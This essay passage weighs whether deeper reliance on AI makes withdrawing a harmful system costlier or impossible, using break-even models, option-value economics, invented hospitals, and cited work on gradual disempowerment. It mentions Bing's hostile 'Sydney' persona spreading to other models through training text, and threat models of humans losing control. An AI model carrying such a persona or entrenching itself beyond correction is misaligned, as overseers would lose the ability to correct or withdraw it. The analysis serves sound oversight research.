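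Competing firms have reasons to spend too little on a reserve, even for functions that deserve one. They pay for it every year, but the emergency may come long after the current managers have left. Customers can see a lower price but can't easily see whether the firm could work without its software. If a failure hits every firm in the industry at once, none of them looks worse than its rivals. Each firm may also count on help from neighbours or consultants, as the attacked hospitals did, without paying to keep that help available.

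Competition sometimes rewards firms for keeping a working fallback. A bank that kept serving customers while its rivals were down could advertise that, and business customers can require a tested fallback in their contracts. But these incentives are weak where most of the harm falls on people who can't choose a provider or check its fallback, such as hospital patients. If a rule required every firm to keep a fallback, no firm would be at a disadvantage for paying for one. The rule would also raise costs for everyone, so regulators should limit it to functions whose loss would quickly do serious harm.

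### How an auditor could check

A rule would achieve little if firms could satisfy it with paperwork. The outages suggest what an auditor should look for.

| What managers may offer | What happened in an outage | What an auditor could do |
|---|---|---|
| A written plan | Irish staff couldn't open plans stored on computers | Ask the night shift to find a printed copy |
| Training records | Baltimore nurses had trained for hours, not weeks | Run one unit by hand for several days |
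| Experienced staff | A veteran nurse's hospital no longer had the old paper routines | Follow one order from doctor to patient without the software |
| Help from neighbours | Other hospitals had working computers to spare | Ask who else is counting on the same help |
| A second AI supplier | Three services failed on the same day | Check what the two suppliers share |

The auditor should choose the date and the staff, and include people who joined after the software arrived. Otherwise managers will put their best people on the shift. The test should last long enough for the first improvised solutions to stop working well, and the auditor should count mistakes as well as completed cases. After the test, the most telling evidence is whether anything changed. Nurses at Ascension's hospital in Austin pressed for improvements after the attack, and a new committee there began updating the binders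 of paper forms and making them the same in every unit, according to National Nurses United. Repeating the test a year later would show whether the binders helped.

Testing a fallback is risky, because patients were more likely to die when hospitals lost their computers. An auditor could start with one ward, with extra staff and a colleague next door who can still see the electronic records and step in if something goes wrong. Even this test may be too dangerous in some hospitals, but managers who object to it for that reason can't also claim to have a working fallback.

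## Whether deeper reliance on AI makes reversal costlier or impossible

An organisation without a working fallback can still withdraw a harmful system if it is prepared to retrain people and accept worse service in the meantime. The argument's fourth premise is that deeper reliance on AI will make withdrawal harder, perhaps impossible. These two claims need separate tests, because withdrawal can become much harder and still be worth doing.

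### When withdrawal is worth the cost

Suppose an agency's AI system causes £*h* of harm a year, and a better system will be ready in *Y* years. If the agency waits, the harm will total £*hY*. If it switches the system off today and gives the work to people, it avoids that harm, but it must spend £*K* on retraining and loses part of the service while it rebuilds.

Let *s* be the value of a full year's service, and *f* the share of the work that staff could do on the first day. *R* is the rebuilding time, as before, but in years. At the start the agency loses service at a rate of *s*(1 − *f*) a year. If capacity rises steadily until staff can do everything, the loss shrinks to nothing over *R* years, so on average it runs at half the starting rate. Switching off at once therefore pays when

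*hY* > *K* + *s*(1 − *f*)*R*/2

Dividing the right-hand side by *Y* gives the yearly harm above which withdrawal is worthwhile. The formula holds only if *R* is no longer than *Y*, because otherwise the better system arrives before people have finished rebuilding.

Suppose two agencies use the same AI for the same service, which is worth £100 million a year, and both expect a better system in five years. One has kept most of its staff practised at doing the work themselves, and the other has not.

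| | Practised agency | Dependent agency |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of the work staff could do at once (*f*) | 80% | 10% |
| Rebuilding time (*R*) | 6 months | 4 years |
| Retraining (*K*) | £5 million | £40 million |
| Service lost while rebuilding | £5 million | £180 million |
| Yearly harm above which switching off at once pays | £2 million | £44 million |

If the AI does £20 million of harm a year, the agency whose staff still practise the work should switch it off today, but the agency that depends on the AI would lose more by switching it off than by keeping it on. An observer might conclude that the first agency controls its machines better, although both have the same software and the same authority over it.

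The weak conclusion, that later reversals will cost more, follows from this if the third premise is true and other things stay equal. Losing skills, staff or records lowers *f* or raises *R* and *K*, and each change raises the harm an agency will tolerate.

The calculation exaggerates the difference because it assumes the agency switches everything off on one day. An agency can often hand the work over gradually, leaving the AI to deal with the cases that staff can't yet take. It then loses no service, but the harm continues on a shrinking share of cases. For the dependent agency, the remaining harm would total 1.8 years' worth, so gradual withdrawal is worthwhile once 5*h* exceeds £40 million plus 1.8*h*, which means once the harm exceeds £12.5 million a year. For the practised agency, the threshold is about £1 million. If the harm is £20 million a year, the dependent agency should therefore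 withdraw after all, but over four years. This works only if the harm falls as the AI handles fewer cases, so it would not work if the agency suspected the system of leaking every file it could reach.

The model also leaves out the higher running cost of manual work. If people cost £10 million a year more than the software for the full five years, both thresholds for switching off immediately rise by £10 million, to £12 million and £54 million. The practised agency's threshold is then six times as high, so an agency might keep a harmful system mainly because people are expensive, even if its staff have forgotten nothing. The model also omits the cost of undoing past decisions and doesn't account for who bears each loss. A few thousand people wrongly accused of fraud may suffer all the harm while millions of taxpayers share the savings. A court could also order the system's withdrawal regardless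 of the total.

Deeper reliance may also change *h*, because organisations tend to rely most on systems that work well. The systems they find hardest to give up may therefore be the ones they least often need to give up, so reversals could become rarer as well as costlier.

No organisation seems to have published the figures needed to test the model. England dropped its grading algorithm four days after the results, the Finnish accountants needed roughly two years to recover after using their program for seven, and Canada is still replacing Phoenix after ten years. Reversal has taken longer where the system was used longer, but the three systems did very different work, and Canada had cut its pay advisers before Phoenix paid anyone. How long an organisation has used a system is a poor guide to how much of the work its staff can still do.

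### Learning about harm too late

The two agencies knew how much harm their system did, but in practice an agency seldom knows this when it starts using a system. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do know, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

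*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains what Collingridge called entrenchment, using his example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution. Later everybody could see the pollution, but other technologies had grown up around the car, so changing one technology meant changing many others.

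Losing fallback capacity is a form of entrenchment inside an organisation. In the first year of an AI system, *f* is high and *h* is unknown. After ten years the agency may know *h* quite well, but *f* may have fallen so far that the knowledge is of little use. The Australian government took more than four years to halt Robodebt's averaging, and was fortunate that its staff had kept reviewing incomes throughout.

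Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and fix it at little expense. He also advised keeping several technical options open. Genus and Stirling note that a system of many small units leaves more options than a system of a few very large units. An agency could follow this advice by introducing AI one office at a time and keeping at least one office on the old method.

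Croy objects that flexibility costs money. An agency deciding how much to buy must estimate how frequent and serious mistakes will be, but Collingridge denied that anyone can make such estimates for a new technology. The mistakes might be trivial. In some cases, such as the search for a cure for AIDS, speed may matter more than being able to turn back. Croy makes the more modest proposal that when people know little, they should pursue a variety of options and make sure that some are easy to correct.

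This objection is sound against a rule that everything should be reversible, but weaker against keeping benefits staff practised in the work, because governments know from decades of experience that automated decisions sometimes lead to false accusations of fraud. Croy makes a similar point about the electric car, whose effects were much easier to forecast in 1990 than those of the petrol car had been in 1908.

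### What it is worth to keep the choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, developed a way to measure the economic value of flexibility in decisions such as whether to build on wild land. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the basic model. A decision-maker can develop the land now or wait until a second period. Development is permanent, and by the second period the decision-maker will know how much the land is worth developed and how much it is worth wild.

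An ordinary cost-benefit analysis replaces each uncertain future value with its average and picks the higher one. That overlooks an advantage of waiting, which is that the decision-maker can choose after learning the truth. Let *A* be the second-period value with development and *B* the value without it, and let *E* stand for the average over everything that might happen. The advantage, which economists call option value (or quasi-option value), is

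*E*[max(*A*, *B*)] − max(*E*[*A*], *E*[*B*])

It can't be negative, and it doesn't depend on any dislike of risk.

When an agency adopts AI, dismissing the staff is the step that is hard to undo. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the AI is sound and will be worth £20 million more next year than having people do the work, and a 20% chance that it has a serious fault and will be worth £40 million less. On average the AI comes out £8 million ahead, so an ordinary analysis favours dismissing the staff now. But an agency that keeps them for the year can go back to them if the fault appears. It then has an 80% chance of gaining £20 million and otherwise loses nothing, for an average gain of £16 million. Keeping the staff is therefore worth up to £8 million, even though they will probably not be needed.

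Collingridge thought nobody could know numbers like the 20%. The agency can avoid some of this difficulty by calculating the break-even chance instead. In the example, the option is worth £40 million multiplied by the chance of a fault. If keeping the staff costs £5 million, the agency only has to judge whether that chance is above 12.5%.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, points out that delaying a decision is worth paying for only if the decision-maker will learn something from the delay. If the fault took ten years to appear, the agency would have to pay its staff for all ten years. It would also have to keep them in practice, or it would be paying for people who could no longer do the work.

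Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out another assumption, that the information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. AI often doesn't fit this assumption, because an agency may find a system's faults only by using it. So the reasoning favours using the AI rather than refusing it, while keeping people who could take over, at least until the agency has seen how the system behaves in both good and bad years.

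### What "impossible" means

In the break-even model, reversal is never impossible. Even if the dependent agency retrained nobody and went without 90% of its service for five years, switching off would be worthwhile once the AI did more than £90 million of harm a year. That result depends on valuing every lost month of service equally. For wages or emergency care, the tenth day without the service is far worse than the first, and at some point no amount of money would persuade people to accept the loss.

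Reversal is then impossible until rebuilding is finished, unless the system can safely keep running in the meantime. It is permanently impossible only if nobody can teach or relearn the work, or if something prevents people from trying.

Two invented hospitals, Ashby and Barton, use the same AI to read 200 emergency scans a day, 80 of which need an answer within hours. Ashby has its radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans, read some scans unaided every week, and together they could read 100 a day. Barton let most of its radiologists go as the AI improved, and the rest could read 10 a day. One morning the supplier announces that the AI has begun to miss a type of brain bleed, and doesn't know when it can fix the fault.

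Ashby and Barton have the same software, legal powers and off switch. When Ashby switches the AI off, it reads the 80 urgent scans and 20 others, and postpones the rest. If Barton switched its AI off, 70 urgent patients a day would have no one to read their scans, and training new radiologists takes years.

Barton can still leave the AI on and save its 10 daily readings for patients with symptoms of a bleed, which would limit the harm without ending it. It can also send scans elsewhere, but Ashby has room for 20 a day, so Barton would need four hospitals like Ashby to cover its 70 urgent scans. Barton can therefore switch off its AI only while enough other hospitals don't depend on theirs. If they all followed its example, each hospital's choice would look reversible on its own, but together the hospitals would be unable to switch off their AI for years.

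If the last person who could read scans unaided retired, the skill would probably not be lost permanently. Learners would still have textbooks and archives of old scans with notes of what surgeons later found. The first radiologists had no teachers either, and worked out what the images meant by comparing them with the patients. Relearning the work that way could take decades, and patients would die in the process. *R* would therefore be very long but not infinite, unless the archives were also lost.

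Barton may have spent the savings on nurses and saved more lives than will be lost because of the fault, so its decision was not necessarily foolish. But it gave up the ability to act on bad news about its AI, and it should have counted that loss when deciding.

### The case for the strong conclusion

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the fullest argument that people could gradually lose control and be unable to regain it. They start from the idea that economies and governments serve people partly because firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, despite the spread of electricity and computers. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could end this because it may replace people in nearly all mental work, whereas earlier machines took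 over narrow tasks and people could move to others.

One of their mechanisms, anticipatory disinvestment, reduces fallback capacity before a machine has taken over any work. If people expect AI to do a job, firms stop training for it and students avoid it. The resulting shortage of skilled people makes AI more necessary. Medical students who expect AI to read scans may not choose radiology, so Ashby could run short of radiologists however well it looks after the ones it has. A shortage would normally raise radiologists' pay and attract recruits, but only if enough hospitals still wanted to employ them.

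Competition is another mechanism for Kulveit and colleagues, as it is for Christiano, and it affects firms as well as countries. They accept that governments could limit AI by law, but expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the reward for evading them grows as AI becomes more valuable.

Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that one part of society could rescue another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the state supports people from taxes on AI profits. People are then safe from the market but dependent on a state that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments have less reason to listen to their citizens. Most withdrawals in the record happened after courts, journalists, voters or civil servants put pressure on somebody who had to answer to them. If that pressure stopped working, nobody could get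 a system switched off, even if staff were practised enough to take over its work.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation can keep the authority to stop a system and still be unable to do without it. They therefore make the narrower argument that delegation should be judged by whether people could reverse it in practice, a test Barton's managers would fail.

Neither paper measures how fast any of this is happening. Sienicki and Sienicki argue only that dependence can make intervention harder, which is the weak conclusion. Kulveit and colleagues reach the strong one, describing the loss of human influence as effectively irreversible, but they argue from competition and political power. Those could make people unwilling to reverse course or unable to make anyone listen, and neither is among the four premises. Lost skill makes the outcome more likely but is not enough to cause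 it. Jedlička adds that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI, and every successful withdrawal is a small interruption.

### Companies that took people back

Some companies have replaced staff with AI and then changed their minds. In late July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia put 45 customer service jobs under review after introducing a voice bot to sort incoming calls (Crozier, 2025, *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*). They were among 90 jobs the bank was cutting (Cootamundra Herald, *Commonwealth Bank reverses AI chatbot job cuts, admits error*). The bank maintained that the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this and lodged a case with the workplace relations tribunal (People Matters, *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*). Union members said that calls were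 rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones (TechRadar, *Now that's an embarassing U-turn*).

On 21 August, about a month after the announcement, the bank admitted that it had been wrong to call the 45 jobs redundant. It apologised and let the staff stay, move to other work or leave. ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked* describes the bank as one of many companies that have dropped plans for automated customer support.

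This is good evidence that replacing people isn't always final, and that a company can find out quickly when a bot can't handle the work. But the bank's fallback was nearly intact. The 45 people had been doing the job weeks earlier and could start again the next morning, so in the model's terms *f* was close to 1 and *R* was close to zero. The bank also reversed a staffing decision, which is a smaller step than withdrawing the bot. Its experience is weak evidence of whether a company could rehire people after five years, when they have found other work and the company's products have changed.

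News reports of rehiring are also unrepresentative. They tend to miss companies that want their old staff back and can't get them, which have little reason to announce it, and companies that are happy with their AI, which have nothing to reverse. As AI gets better, fewer companies will discover within a month that replacing staff was a mistake, and those with reason to reverse the decision will tend to find out later, when it is harder to do.

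### Replacing one AI with another

The dependent agency doesn't need people who can do the work if it can use a different AI. Suppose a second supplier's system could do 95% of the work immediately and all of it after a month, and would cost £2 million to set up. The agency would lose about £0.2 million of service during the changeover. Withdrawal would then be worthwhile once the harm exceeded about £0.44 million a year, which is lower than the threshold for even the practised agency using people.

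An economy could depend more on AI every year while any particular AI became easier to give up. This is the most serious challenge to the fourth premise, because it applies to both conclusions. Organisations already change software suppliers when they are unhappy with them, and good general-purpose models should make that easier, since a new model needs less custom programming than a conventional program does.

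Replacing one supplier's AI system with another's fails if the substitute has the same fault. Kulveit and colleagues show that a fault can spread between suppliers who share no code. In their example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes slipped into a moody and occasionally hostile character that called itself Sydney in early 2023. People posted the conversations online, and companies later trained models on text that included those posts. Models from other companies, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, would then take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but a subtler fault could spread the same way and be harder to spot.

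Having several models to choose from protects an agency much less if their faults have a common cause. Suppose an agency can choose among five models, each with a 10% chance of a certain fault. If the chances are independent, all five will have the fault only once in 100,000 times. But if there is a 5% chance that their common training material gives it to all of them, the agency will have no sound substitute at least one time in 20. Adding a sixth model trained on the same material would hardly reduce that risk.

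Sometimes an agency has no choice of models. When many products are built on one model, they all inherit its weaknesses. *AI as Normal Technology*, the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, compares this with the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. An older version of the model may not have the fault, but the agency can use it only if the supplier still offers it and the agency's other software still works with it.

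Switching to another AI also doesn't help an agency that has to stop using AI for the task altogether. A court might rule that a person must decide whether someone goes to prison, or the public might refuse to accept a machine's judgement about which children to take into care. Such cases could be a small share of all withdrawals, but they are the ones in which people most want to know that they can take the work back.

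### Using AI to retrain people

AI might shorten the rebuilding time. Kulveit and colleagues, though pessimistic overall, expect it to offer individual teaching on a scale that human teachers could never match. If AI tutors halved both the dependent agency's rebuilding time and its retraining cost, switching off at once would pay when the harm reached £22 million a year, rather than £44 million. That threshold would still be 11 times the practised agency's.

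Tutoring would work best for skills that somebody has written down. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, points out that much of what an organisation knows is tacit. The paper uses this to explain why AI will be slow to learn people's jobs, but it would also limit what AI could teach. An AI tutor could explain the benefit rules to a new caseworker, but not how the office used to handle a frightened claimant with half the documents missing, unless it had learned that from the people who left.

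Doctors who learn from a faulty system may also pick up its faults. If Barton's AI can't detect a certain kind of bleed, doctors who learn from its readings may not learn to spot it either. To teach them, the hospital would need old scans with confirmed diagnoses, or a tutor it had good reason to think was free of the fault. Learners would also need real cases to practise on, and those take time to arrive.

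### Whether slow adoption leaves time to adapt

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that society will become so dependent so fast, because they expect AI to spread through important work over decades, as electricity did. Nearly 40 years passed between Edison's first central power station and a clear rise in productivity, because factory owners had to rearrange their buildings and workforce before they benefited much from electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor also collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child abuse, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods.

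Narayanan and Kapoor think failures will discourage organisations from giving up too much control, because they expect poorly controlled AI to make too many errors to be good business. For example, a hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected what doctors had already concluded. Narayanan and Kapoor want designers to make actions reversible wherever possible, and to have systems fall back on a simple fixed rule when something goes wrong.

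Slow adoption gives organisations time to notice that they are losing the people who could take the work back, but experts retire over the same decades. The time helps only if somebody uses it to measure what staff can still do. The Commonwealth Bank replaced staff quickly, and everyone who could correct the mistake was still there. A bank that replaced the same people over 20 years, as each one left, might never have a month in which anything seemed to go wrong.

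Likewise, a system's errors limit reliance on it only if they happen often enough. The Finnish accountants stopped following their program's work because it was so reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor foresee jobs in controlling AI, which would keep people alert to its failures, but those people could take over only if they also did some of the work themselves. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, adds that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but not continue at that pace.

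Narayanan and Kapoor have a better answer to the worry about competition. Companies have often cut corners on safety to keep up with rivals, in industries such as steamboats, mining and meatpacking. These races ended when regulators made companies bear the cost of their own accidents. A legal duty to keep a fallback could work the same way. Between countries, they see no straightforward reason for a race, since a country that uses AI carelessly mostly hurts its own people. They point out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power.

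Their comparison excludes military AI, which also limits the answer. An army that withdrew a faulty air defence system might have only minutes to replace it before an enemy noticed, and its rivals would have no reason to wait while it retrained people. It also could not count on their help, as Barton could count on Ashby's. If any reversal is impossible in practice, it will probably be one like this, where the function can't pause and someone else gains from the interruption.
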